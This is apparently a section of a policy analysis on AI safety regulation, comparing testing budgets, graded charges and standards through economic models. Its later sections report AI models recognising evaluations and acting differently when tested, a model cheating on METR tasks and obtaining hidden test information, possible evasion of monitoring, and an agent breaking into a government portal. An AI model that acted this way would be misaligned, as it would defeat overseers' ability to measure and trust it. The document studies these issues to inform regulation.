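OpenAI told the inquiry that it would support compulsory disclosure, because clear rules would spare it from inventing its own standard. It now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if a model contacts the internet unexpectedly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. A regulator could require such alarms and test them at random by having an agent contact a dummy website during a training run and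 timing how long the developer takes to report it.

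## Using test results as the measure of safety

In practice, a screening menu or graded charge would have to reward a test score instead of the safety level q. This gives developers a reason for *score gaming*, which means raising the score without raising q. Strong rewards can also do damage without gaming, if developers concentrate on the dangers the tests cover and neglect the rest.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

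Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use teacher pay to introduce the problem. If a school pays teachers according to their students' scores in basic skills, the teachers will spend more time on those skills and less on curiosity or writing, which the tests do not cover. Some may also cheat, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 when she gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

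In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of each. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of the measured task adds to the marginal cost of the unmeasured one, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task's marginal cost rises on its own. If the measurement is exact, the best reward for each unit of the measured task is:

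B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of measured safety is worth 12, a unit of unmeasured safety is worth 10, and each extra unit of the first displaces half a unit of the second. The best reward is then 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 7. If it displaced a whole unit, the best reward would be 2. But if work on the tested dangers makes the untested ones easier to deal with, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher than 12. Noisy measurement lowers the best reward if the worker dislikes risk.

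Sometimes it is best not to reward measured performance at all. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder paid attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best if the job is worthless without attention to detail and the builder finds both kinds of effort equally tiring. Under those conditions, any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all their effort into meeting the deadline.

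This result assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus. The developers in our example would do none, because they get no private benefit from safety. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that restricting how workers spend their time can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. A flat testing budget is a restriction of this kind. It gives developers no reason to focus on dangers that tests cover over dangers that tests miss, but it also gives them no reason to look for the dangers that tests miss.

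The theory fits some facts about ordinary businesses. In the data that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, but a manager doesn't, so giving the manager a strong sales bonus would be risky for the company. An AI developer that could not pay for a catastrophe is in some ways closer to the manager, because it would not bear the full loss.

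### What gaming costs in the example

Suppose a developer can raise its score from q to q + g, without any real improvement, at a cost of γg²/2. The higher γ is, the harder the test is to game.

Under the graded charge of 12 per point, with a baseline of 9, a developer games the score until the next false point would cost 12, which gives g = 12/γ. Gaming costs the developer 72/γ, so the average net gain falls from 54 to 54 − 72/γ.

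If γ is 4, each developer spends 18 to add 3 false points to its score. The low-cost developer still reaches a safety level of 12, but it scores 15 and collects a rebate of 72 instead of 36. The high-cost developer still reaches 6, but it scores 9 and pays no fee instead of 36. Rebates now exceed fees, leaving the regulator with an average deficit of 36 per developer.

| γ | False points | Net gain at a price of 12 | Deficit per developer | Net gain at the best price |
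|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.25 | 52.5 | 3 | 52.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 48 | 12 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 36 | 36 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 72 | 32.4 |

If developers relabel half of the flat budget, the charge does as well as the budget when γ is about 12. When γ is lower, meaning the test is easier to game, the half-relabelled budget does better. If developers spend the budget honestly and well, the charge does better only when γ is above about 47. Nobody knows what γ is for real safety tests, and it probably varies a lot between them.

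The last column shows what happens if the regulator lowers the price to discourage gaming. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention this remedy in a note on manipulated measures, where the best reward balances the real work it produces against the waste. When γ is 4, the best price is 9. Developers then add only 2.25 false points, but their real safety levels also fall, to 9 and 4.5.

The regulator could instead keep the price at 12 and raise the baseline to 12. That would remove the deficit but not the waste. The high-cost developer's burden would be 90, compared with 72 if nobody could game the score.

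A flat standard relies on the same score, so it has the same problem. If γ is 4 and each developer must score 8, the low-cost developer reaches a real safety level of 6.4 and the high-cost one reaches 5.3. The average net gain falls from 48 to about 36.3. Developers replace some of their real work with false points under the standard, whereas under the charge they add false points to that work.

Gaming could do much more harm than this. If it required the same engineers as real safety work, and a false point cost as much as a real one, developers would have no financial reason to prefer real points. If they chose only false ones, they would spend 72 and 36 without improving safety, and the net gain of 54 would become a loss of 54.

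### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even an honestly obtained score may be weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a share p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n trials with no dangerous failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

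The table uses two invented prices: $10 for a short automated conversation, and $1,000 for a long task that an expert checks.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below | Cost at $10 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $300,000 | $30 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $3 million | $300 million |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | $30 million | $3 billion |

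A model that fails once in 100,000 uses would fail about 100 times a day if it were used 10 million times a day. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials if the model never fails, and about 474,000 if it fails once.

A fixed testing budget can only rule out failures above a certain rate. If developers spent all of the best flat budget, $52.5 million, on trials at $1,000 each, they could run 52,500 trials, enough to rule out failure rates above about 1 in 17,500. Halving that rate would cost twice as much. A regulator worried about a particular failure should therefore decide what rate it can tolerate and work out the testing cost from that. A budget set as a fixed share of revenue doesn't take that rate into account. No plausible testing budget will be enough to rule out the rarest failures.

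Testers need fewer trials if they know where failures can happen. Suppose a dangerous failure can happen only in conversations about biology, which make up 1 percent of all uses. Testers can then show that the overall rate is below 1 in 100,000 by showing that the rate in biology conversations is below 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 trials. But if failures can also happen in other conversations, they will not have shown that the overall rate is that low.

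The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The bound also applies to ordinary use, whereas an attacker will keep trying until something works.

A bonus for a clean test record would give developers little incentive to make rare failures rarer. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99 percent chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure. A model that fails ten times as often has a 90 percent chance, so its developer would collect the bonus nearly as often.

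The regulator also has to see every run. Suppose a model fails so often that it has only a 5 percent chance of passing the full set of trials. If the developer can run the set 20 times and report only the best result, its chance of having a pass to report rises to 64 percent.

### Why a checklist can fail

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator that sees only test results can keep every non-compliant provider out of the market and every compliant one in. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee C to enter and chooses a license, which sets how much it can earn, up to a limit R, depending on its test results. For the scheme to work, no license can let a non-compliant provider expect to earn more than the fee, and every compliant provider must have at least one license that does.

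Suppose first that the license pays R if the provider passes a test and nothing if it doesn't. To deter non-compliance, the test must give a non-compliant provider at most a C/R chance of passing. If the fee is 36 and deployment is worth 720, the limit is 5 percent, and 300,000 trials would be just enough to deter a provider whose model fails once in 100,000 uses. If deployment were worth 7,200, the limit would be 0.5 percent and deterrence would take about 530,000 trials. Larger developers therefore need more testing, but the amount grows much more slowly than their earnings.

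Each provider has an *evidence distribution*, the pattern of results its service would produce over many tests. In their central theorem, Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if the set of failing distributions is closed and convex. When it is, a suitable set of licenses exists.

The set of failing distributions is convex if any mixture of two failing distributions also fails. Convexity is necessary because a mixture's expected earnings are the average of what its parts would earn. If two failing providers can't expect to recover the fee under any license, a provider whose results are a half-and-half mixture of theirs can't either. A rule that counts the mixture as compliant would therefore drive a compliant provider out of the market.

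Closed means that a distribution also fails if failing distributions can get arbitrarily close to it, so a provider exactly on the threshold has to count as failing.

Checklists usually break the convexity condition. Suppose a model must score above 70 on each of two tests.

| | Cyber test | Biology test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | Fails |
| Model B | 60 | 90 | Fails |
| Service that uses A or B at random | 75 | 75 | Passes |

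The provider has not improved either model, and half of the biology questions still go to the one that is unsafe for biology. But a provider with a single model that scored 75 on both tests would have the same results, so a regulator that sees only those results has to admit both providers or neither.

This happens in general because a provider fails a checklist if it fails any item. The failing set is therefore the union of the failing sets for each test, and a union of convex sets usually isn't convex. Rules based on a model's accuracy for the group it serves worst have the same problem.

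One solution is to treat every mixture of failing distributions as failing. If each test has a maximum score of 100, the regulator in the example would have to require a total above 170. That would exclude a provider that scored 80 on both tests, even though it met the original requirement. The regulator could instead set a minimum for the average score, which satisfies the theorem at any threshold. But then a good cyber score could make up for a dangerous biology score.

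Singh and colleagues tested the problem in a simulation with three prohibited distributions. A provider that mixed all three got a license from a regulator that checked against each one separately, but not from one that checked against all their mixtures. Their other experiments used bird photographs and simulated fairness data, so they show that the mathematics works on small problems but not that a regulator could run such a scheme for frontier models. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can't look inside the service. A regulator that could see a provider was using two models could test each of them.

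### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use, but many models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. For a random pair with one record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

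These figures are probably an upper limit on what the models would detect without a prompt, if their answers were honest. The records of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

Models mention tests unprompted much less often, and the rate varies widely with the model and the test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that the rate rose from 1 or 2 percent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 percent in an experimental model. But Li and colleagues cite work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its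 own tests, but warns that models probably sometimes notice a test without mentioning it.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when they added it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of reasoning models in which the models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), another study found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

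A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous ability or act more cooperatively than usual, according to IAPS's policy analysis *Evaluation Awareness*. Li and colleagues add that it may behave worse than usual, because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Since the scores may be distorted in either direction, the regulator can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

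More testing of the same kind doesn't help distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally that the two can produce identical test results. The second model doesn't need to recognise tests reliably, since any feature that is more common in tests than in real use could affect its behaviour.

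The 3/n bound can also weaken when a model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 60,000 of 300,000 trials without a failure are then evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the tester can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 20,000, instead of 1 in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the tester can't use the trials to rule out any failure rate in ordinary use.

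*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

A developer can benefit from an unrealistic test even if it did nothing to make the test unrealistic. If making the test more realistic lowers a model's score by 3 points, the graded charge costs the developer 36. Under a flat budget, the lower score would cost it nothing, and it could count what it spent on improving the test as testing.

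### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models may also cheat on tests, and evaluators must then decide how to score the result. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully in 50% of attempts.

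GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It calculated three estimates, each time treating these attempts differently.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
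| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts also left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

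A time horizon measures capability, not safety, but a regulator could easily use one to decide which models need stricter safeguards. If the limit were 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it on the first estimate and above it on the other two. The regulator could set the scoring rule in advance, but METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

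METR still believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An expert evaluator can make that kind of judgment, but it would be hard to write into a contract that pays 12 per point.

METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI had detected the bad behaviour, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that paid developers for each reduction in detected cheating would therefore reward better concealment as well as real improvement.

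### Making the score harder to game

A regulator can keep some tests secret until it uses them. Developers then can't prepare for the exact questions, which makes false points more expensive. If this raised γ from 4 to 12, the net gain in the example would rise from 36 to 48, so secret tests would be worth up to 12 per developer.

Secret tests become less useful with each use, because the developer gets some idea of what the next one will contain. The regulator would have to keep writing new ones, which is manageable for a few hundred questions but not for 300,000. Hiding a test from the developer also doesn't necessarily hide it from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a hidden set of tests during one of METR's tasks. A model may also detect from the look of an unfamiliar task that it is a test.

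Using several measures can make gaming less profitable. Suppose the score is the average of four tests, and a developer has to game each one separately at the old cost. A false point on one test now adds only a quarter of a point to the average. With γ at 4, the developer adds 0.75 false points to each test, the waste falls from 18 to 4.5, and the net gain rises from 36 to 49.5. But if the same trick raises all four scores, the extra tests don't help. This could happen with a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

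Using more measures also leaves less work unmeasured, which reduces the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Averaging the scores avoids the problem with checklists but lets good scores make up for bad ones. A regulator could still set a separate minimum for the most dangerous ability and accept that the rule would sometimes admit or exclude the wrong provider.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another approach, which is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest. Strong incentives for the first worker then don't draw effort away from the other tasks. A developer could similarly have one team that improves test scores and another that looks for dangers nobody has a test for. But the regulator rewards the company as a whole, so managers could move people from the second team to the first. The regulator would have to protect the second team with a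 minimum budget.

Evaluators can also measure how easily models recognise their tests. Li and colleagues recommend publishing this with the results, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports both how often models raise the possibility of a test unprompted and how often they recognise one when asked. A regulator could give less weight to tests that models recognise easily. This would not correct the scores, because a model can recognise a test without acting on it, but it would give developers and evaluators a reason to build more realistic tests.

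Independent evaluators remove the developer's control over which runs count and how to score them, but their independence has limits. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and computing credits. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could give evaluators public funding and a right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

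Evaluators also need to see more than the finished model. METR argues that tests before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. It therefore proposes examining incidents inside the company and asking whether training might have suppressed signs of worse behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model had identified a possible test, and found them in about 1 in 1,000 of the training records it monitored. An outside evaluator who saw only the model's answers could not have made that check.

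## Choosing between a budget and an incentive scheme

A graded charge or a menu rewards developers for safety, so it works only if the regulator can measure safety. With a flat testing budget, the regulator has to check only what developers spent and whether the work was useful. The regulator should therefore establish what it can verify before it compares the schemes. After that, the choice depends on who pays, how much developers' costs differ, and whether harm rises sharply once safety falls below some level.

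### What the regulator can verify

A regulator can reward a test result if an independent evaluator can repeat the test, the test resembles the real danger, and neither the developer nor the model can easily game it. Tests of whether a model refuses ordinary harmful requests may come close to meeting these conditions, since an evaluator can run thousands of them at low cost, but most tests for rare catastrophes do not.

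Sometimes a regulator can tell whether a developer has taken a precaution but not how much safety it added. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the standard economic comparison of charges and direct orders, gives the example of open-pit mines. The pollution that seeps into the ground is hard to measure, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed a particular technology, so a rule requiring the technology would work where a charge per unit of pollution would not. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that a developer stores a model's weights on isolated machines, but can't measure how much safety this adds.

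If the regulator can't trust the scores, it should ask whether it can verify spending. Reading the accounts is not enough, because a developer can have genuine invoices for useless tests. If the regulator can verify neither results nor spending, it can only inspect particular precautions and make developers pay for harm.

The best choice can differ from one danger to the next. A regulator could charge developers when their models fail to refuse harmful requests, set a budget for searching for dangers that nobody has a test for, and order specific protections against theft.

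### Who pays

The table gives the results for the example, in which each unit of safety is worth 12, reaching level q costs θq²/2, and θ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The last column assumes that deployment earns nothing, so the state covers every cost from taxes and loses an extra 0.3 for each unit it raises. Results in that column can't fairly be compared with those in the first column.

| Scheme | Net gain if developers pay | Deployment value that keeps the high-cost developer | Net gain if the state pays |
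|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows θ | 54 | 36 | 41.5 |
| Menu of two contracts | 54 | 63 | 40.1 |
| Graded charge | 54 | 72 | 38.6 |
| Graded charge, gamed scores (γ = 4) | 36 | 54 | 23.9 |
| Flat budget, all well spent | 52.5 | 52.5 | 40.4 |
| Flat budget, half relabelled | 48.0 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Flat budget, half wasted | 21.7 | 52.5 | 16.7 |
| Flat standard | 48 | 64 | 34.3 |

In the rows with gaming, relabelling and waste, the regulator has set its terms as if everyone were honest. When developers pay, the schemes differ by at most 6 if everyone is honest, but waste makes the budget worse by about 31 and gaming makes the charge worse by 18. In this example, how well the regulator runs a scheme therefore matters more than which scheme it picks.

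If developers pay, the regulator should also consider how profitable they are. The charge burdens the high-cost developer most, and the budget burdens it least among the schemes that don't require the regulator to know θ.

If the state reimburses developers, an honest budget and an honest menu do about equally well. Good evaluators then matter even more, because developers are less careful with money they get back.

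### How far costs differ

Suppose the low-cost developer still has θ = 1, but the high-cost developer's θ can be closer to or further from 1. Developers pay, and the regulator chooses the best standard or budget for each case.

| High-cost developer's θ | Graded charge | Flat budget | Flat standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 66 | 65.9 | 65.5 |
| 2 | 54 | 52.5 | 48 |
| 5 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 24 |

In every row, the charge achieves what a regulator that knew θ could. When costs are nearly equal, though, it does almost no better than the other two rules, so the regulator may as well choose whichever is easiest to enforce.

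When θ is 1 or 5, the flat standard does badly because no single level suits both developers. The best compromise, q = 4, is only a third of the low-cost developer's efficient level of 12. It is also well above the high-cost developer's efficient level of 2.4, and that developer has to spend 40 to meet it. The best flat budget requires each developer to spend 37.7, which brings the low-cost developer to about 8.7 and the high-cost one to about 3.9.

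A wider spread in θ also makes imperfect measurement more tolerable. When θ is 1 or 5, the charge beats an honest budget once γ, the difficulty of gaming the score, exceeds about 13, rather than about 47 when θ is 1 or 2. The wider spread also improves the budget relative to the standard. A third of the budget could be wasted before its net gain fell to the standard's 24, compared with about 8 percent in the original example.

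The regulator could roughly estimate how much safety costs vary between developers by having each one run the same few tests and comparing the bills. This would not reveal the cost of safety work in general, but a tenfold difference in the bills would be a reason against a flat standard.

The charge has the highest net gain when developers' costs vary widely, but it leaves the high-cost developer at a safety level of 2.4. This is efficient if a unit of safety is worth 12 wherever it occurs, but it could be terrible if a developer at 2.4 is dangerous in a way that one at 4 is not.

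### Fixing the price or fixing the safety level

Weitzman's comparison deals with this last problem. A graded charge fixes the price of safety and lets the safety level vary with developers' costs, while a flat standard fixes the safety level and lets the cost of the last unit vary. A regulator that knew everything could get the same result either way. Weitzman also points out that finding the right price takes exactly the same information as finding the right quantity, so prices have no general informational advantage.

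The two differ when the regulator has to commit itself before it knows the costs. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, a set of lecture slides on Weitzman's paper, starts from the best standard, q̂, and draws straight lines for costs and benefits near it:

- the next unit of safety costs C′ + α + C″(q − q̂)
- the next unit is worth B′ + B″(q − q̂) on average.

Here α is the part of the cost that the regulator doesn't know. It has mean zero and variance σ². C″ is how fast the cost of the next unit rises, and B″ is how fast its value changes, which is negative or zero. At q̂ the expected cost and value of the next unit are equal, so C′ = B′.

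Under a standard the developer stays at q̂ whatever α turns out to be. Under a price of B′ it moves to q̂ − α/C″, doing more when safety is unexpectedly cheap and less when it is expensive. Subtracting the change in cost from the change in benefit, and averaging over α, gives Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

The price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when the value of the next unit falls more slowly than its cost rises, and the standard is better when the value falls faster. The choice matters more when uncertainty about costs, σ², is greater, but this uncertainty doesn't change which option is better.

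In the example, each unit is always worth 12, so B″ is zero and the charge must do better than the standard. At the best standard of 8, the next unit costs either 8 or 16, which is 4 either side of 12, so σ² is 16. The average C″ is 1.5. The formula gives the charge an advantage of 16/3, or about 5.3, and the true advantage is 54 − 48 = 6. With θ at 1 or 5, the formula gives about 10.7 and the true figure is 19.2. The formula is less accurate there because θ changes the slope of the cost line as well as its height, and when the spread is wide, the difference in slopes is too large to ignore.

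Now suppose a unit is still worth 12 at q = 8, but its value falls by 3 with each further unit. Then B″ is −3 and Δ is about −5.3, so the standard is better by about as much as the charge was before.

Safety levels vary with developers' costs less under a flat budget than under the charge, but more than under the standard. If θ can be 1 or 2, the low-cost developer reaches twice the safety level of the high-cost one under the charge, about 1.4 times its level under the budget, and the same level under the standard.

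Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that governments whose choices affect each other should still follow this rule, each comparing its own two slopes, provided that the uncertainties in different places are independent. California and the European Union could therefore sensibly choose different instruments for the same developers.

### When harm jumps below some level

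Weitzman's 1974 paper gives a simple case in which setting a price would be foolish. An emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient, because a flight costs some of them much more than others. But if the government offers a price per flight instead, airlines may supply too few planes, which would be a disaster, or too many, and the extra ones would be useless.

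Some AI safeguards may work like this. Security that is almost good enough to stop a thief from stealing a model's weights may be worth little more than no security. In the example, suppose society loses an extra 100 whenever a developer's q is below 8, and θ is again either 1 or 2.

| Rule | Low-cost developer reaches | High-cost developer reaches | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat budget of 52.5 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
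| Graded charge alone | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Flat standard of 8 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| Flat budget of 64, all well spent | 11.3 | 8 | 51.9 |
| Floor of 8 plus the charge | 12 | 8 | 52 |

The charge gave the best result before, but now it does almost as badly as the old budget. The high-cost developer stops at 6 because two more units would cost it 28 and earn it only 24. A minimum safety level of 8 fixes this, and keeping the charge above that minimum gives the low-cost developer a reason to continue to 12. A regulator that knew θ could achieve at most 52.

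Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), shows that combining the two is often the best policy. Under his assumptions, the best reward for producing an amount x is

px − (w/2)(x − x̂)² + a constant

where p is a price, x̂ is a target and w is the weight on the penalty for missing it. If w is zero, this is a pure price, and if w is enormous, it is a fixed quota. When the uncertainties are independent, w should equal the rate at which the value of another unit falls, so the target matters more as benefits become more sharply curved.

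That formula assumes smooth curves, so it doesn't hold when there is a sudden jump. But Weitzman notes that the problem is easy when each firm's contribution to society's benefit is separate from the others'. The best reward for each firm is then its expected contribution to that benefit. In the example, this would be a payment of 12 per unit of safety and a fine of 100 for any developer below 8, which leads to the same safety levels as the floor plus the charge.

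A budget of 64 nearly matches this combination and costs the high-cost developer less. That developer would pay 88 under the floor plus the charge, if fees and rebates balance. But the budget leaves no margin for waste. If only 1 percent of the money buys no safety, the high-cost developer's safety level ends up just below 8 and the net gain falls from 51.9 to 1.3. The regulator could allow for 10 percent waste by raising the budget to about 71. The extra spending would reduce the net gain by less than 1 if nobody wasted anything, and the gain would still be about 45 if everyone wasted a tenth.

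A floor on test scores needs a margin too. If developers can game the score and γ is 4, the high-cost developer scores 9 with a true safety level of 6. It passes the floor of 8, but the extra loss still occurs, and the average net gain is −14. To get a true safety level of 8 from that developer, the regulator would have to raise the floor to 12, and developers would then put so much effort into gaming that the net gain would be only 27. If the regulator can verify spending but not scores, a budget with a margin is a much better way to enforce a threshold.

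Nobody is likely to know exactly where the threshold is, and in this example it is better to guess too high than too low. A flat standard of 9 yields 47.25, less than 1 below what a standard of 8 yields. With a standard of 7.9, both developers would be below the threshold, and society would lose the full 100 for each.

The choice is harder when there is a safety threshold and developers' costs vary widely. A developer with θ = 5 would have to spend 160 to reach the threshold of 8, for safety that is worth 96 apart from the jump in value there. The regulator then has to decide whether that developer's products are valuable enough to justify letting it deploy.

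### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

In all these calculations, the regulator knows what safety is worth but not what it costs the developer. In the May 2026 version of their model, which has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro and colleagues instead study a regulator that does not know how dangerous a developer believes its own system to be.

The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer decides how many people can use its finished system. Each user adds to a harm that falls on everyone, but nobody knows how large that harm is. A limited release may reveal more about the harm, and the chance of this rises with the number of users. In the second period, the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the system. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, and only the developer knows how optimistic it is.

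Making developers pay for the harm they cause works perfectly if they share the regulator's beliefs and can pay in full. An optimistic developer, however, expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will. The earlier precaution costs $50 million and, by the regulator's estimate, prevents $100 million of expected harm. A developer that thinks accidents are a tenth as likely as the regulator does expects the precaution to save it only $10 million, so it skips the precaution even if it has ample assets.

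The regulator could instead tax each release according to its own estimate of the harm. This deals with part of the disagreement, but an optimistic developer also expects the limited release to go well, so it puts a higher value on learning the result and wants to include more users. To correct this, the regulator would have to tailor the tax to the developer's beliefs, and the developer would then claim to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

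A developer's beliefs can greatly affect the size of the limited release it chooses. In the model, the chance that a release to µ users reveals the risk is (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is less than 1. If α is one half, the number of users a developer wants is proportional to the square of the ratio of the answer's expected value to the cost of exposing one more user. If the regulator would choose 1,000 users, a developer that puts this ratio twice as high would choose 4,000, as long as that is below κ.

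A tax that charges every developer the same rate per user can correct only for the average belief, so some developers still have too many test users and others too few. A cap works better because every developer in the model wants more users than the cap allows. If the regulator limits the first release to 1,000 users, each developer chooses exactly 1,000. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator gets the best outcome for society, by its own estimate of the risks, without learning what any developer believes.

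A financial incentive can still work as well as the cap. An appendix describes a tax that takes all the revenue of any developer whose release is the wrong size and nothing from the rest, which in effect makes it a cap that the tax office enforces.

### Why the 2023 version reached a different answer

In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing had to be combined with liability. That version differs in what the developer controls and believes.

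| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses | How novel the system is, and how many people use it | How many people use it |
| Its beliefs about harm | The same as the regulator's | Private, and often more optimistic |
| Testing, then approval | Not enough, because the developer builds something too novel | Reaches the best outcome |
| Liability, if the developer can pay in full | Reaches the best outcome | Fails, because the developer expects to pay too little |

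In the 2023 version, more novel systems are riskier. Approval at the end can block a dangerous system, but it doesn't make the developer bear the harm from systems that pass, so the developer still aims for too much novelty. Liability corrects that choice. Limited liability alone lets the developer release too early, but adding compulsory testing solves this whenever testing is worthwhile. Approval is then unnecessary, because after a bad test result even limited damages would take all the developer's revenue, so it withdraws the system voluntarily.

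Real developers choose what to build and may also be too optimistic about it, and neither version covers both. Keeping some liability alongside approval would be reasonable because approval comes too late to influence the design, but the models don't prove that this is best.

Both versions also leave out much of what makes a testing budget or a menu difficult. In both, the developer can't make its system safer by spending more, so hidden safety costs don't arise. Guerreiro and colleagues say that their limited release produces information that neither side had before, rather than screening developers by type. Both versions also assume that the results are public and that nobody manipulates them. The scheme would fail if an AI model recognised a limited release and behaved well for that reason.

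In the models, harm also depends on the number of users. This assumption fits dangers like fraud or misinformation better than damage that a system causes before it has any customers. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal during an internal task, and a cap on public users would not have stopped it. Finally, the developer has to be able to reverse the release, which it can't do once it has published an AI system's weights. In that case, the regulator should approve or forbid the release on the evidence available beforehand.

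Their case against taxes is weaker against the graded charge. A developer that receives 12 for each unit of measured safety has the same reason to work on safety whether or not it thinks the danger is real. Disagreement about risk is therefore a reason to prefer rewards for test results over liability for harm, if the tests are good. But setting that rate requires knowing that a unit is worth 12. For a new kind of system, a regulator could start with a limited release and set the charge or the budget based on what it learns.

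### Falling compliance costs

A rule that fits developers' costs today may not fit them in two years. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI systems will take over much of the work that AI regulation requires, including attacking other models to find flaws, running evaluations, monitoring for incidents and writing reports. It would then cost less to reach any given level of confidence in a model's safety.

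Suppose automation halves both developers' costs in the example, so that θ is 0.5 or 1.

| Rule set before costs fell | Net gain if the rule stays the same | Net gain if the regulator resets it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat standard of 8 | 72 | 96 |
| Flat budget of 52.5 | 95.9 | 104.9 |
| Graded charge of 12 | 108 | 108 |

The old standard is now far too low, since the best one would be 16. The old budget does better than the old standard because the same money buys more safety, although the best budget is now about 105. Under the charge, developers double their safety levels without new instructions. But with the old baseline of 9, the regulator would owe each developer an average of 108 in rebates, so it would have to raise the baseline to 18.

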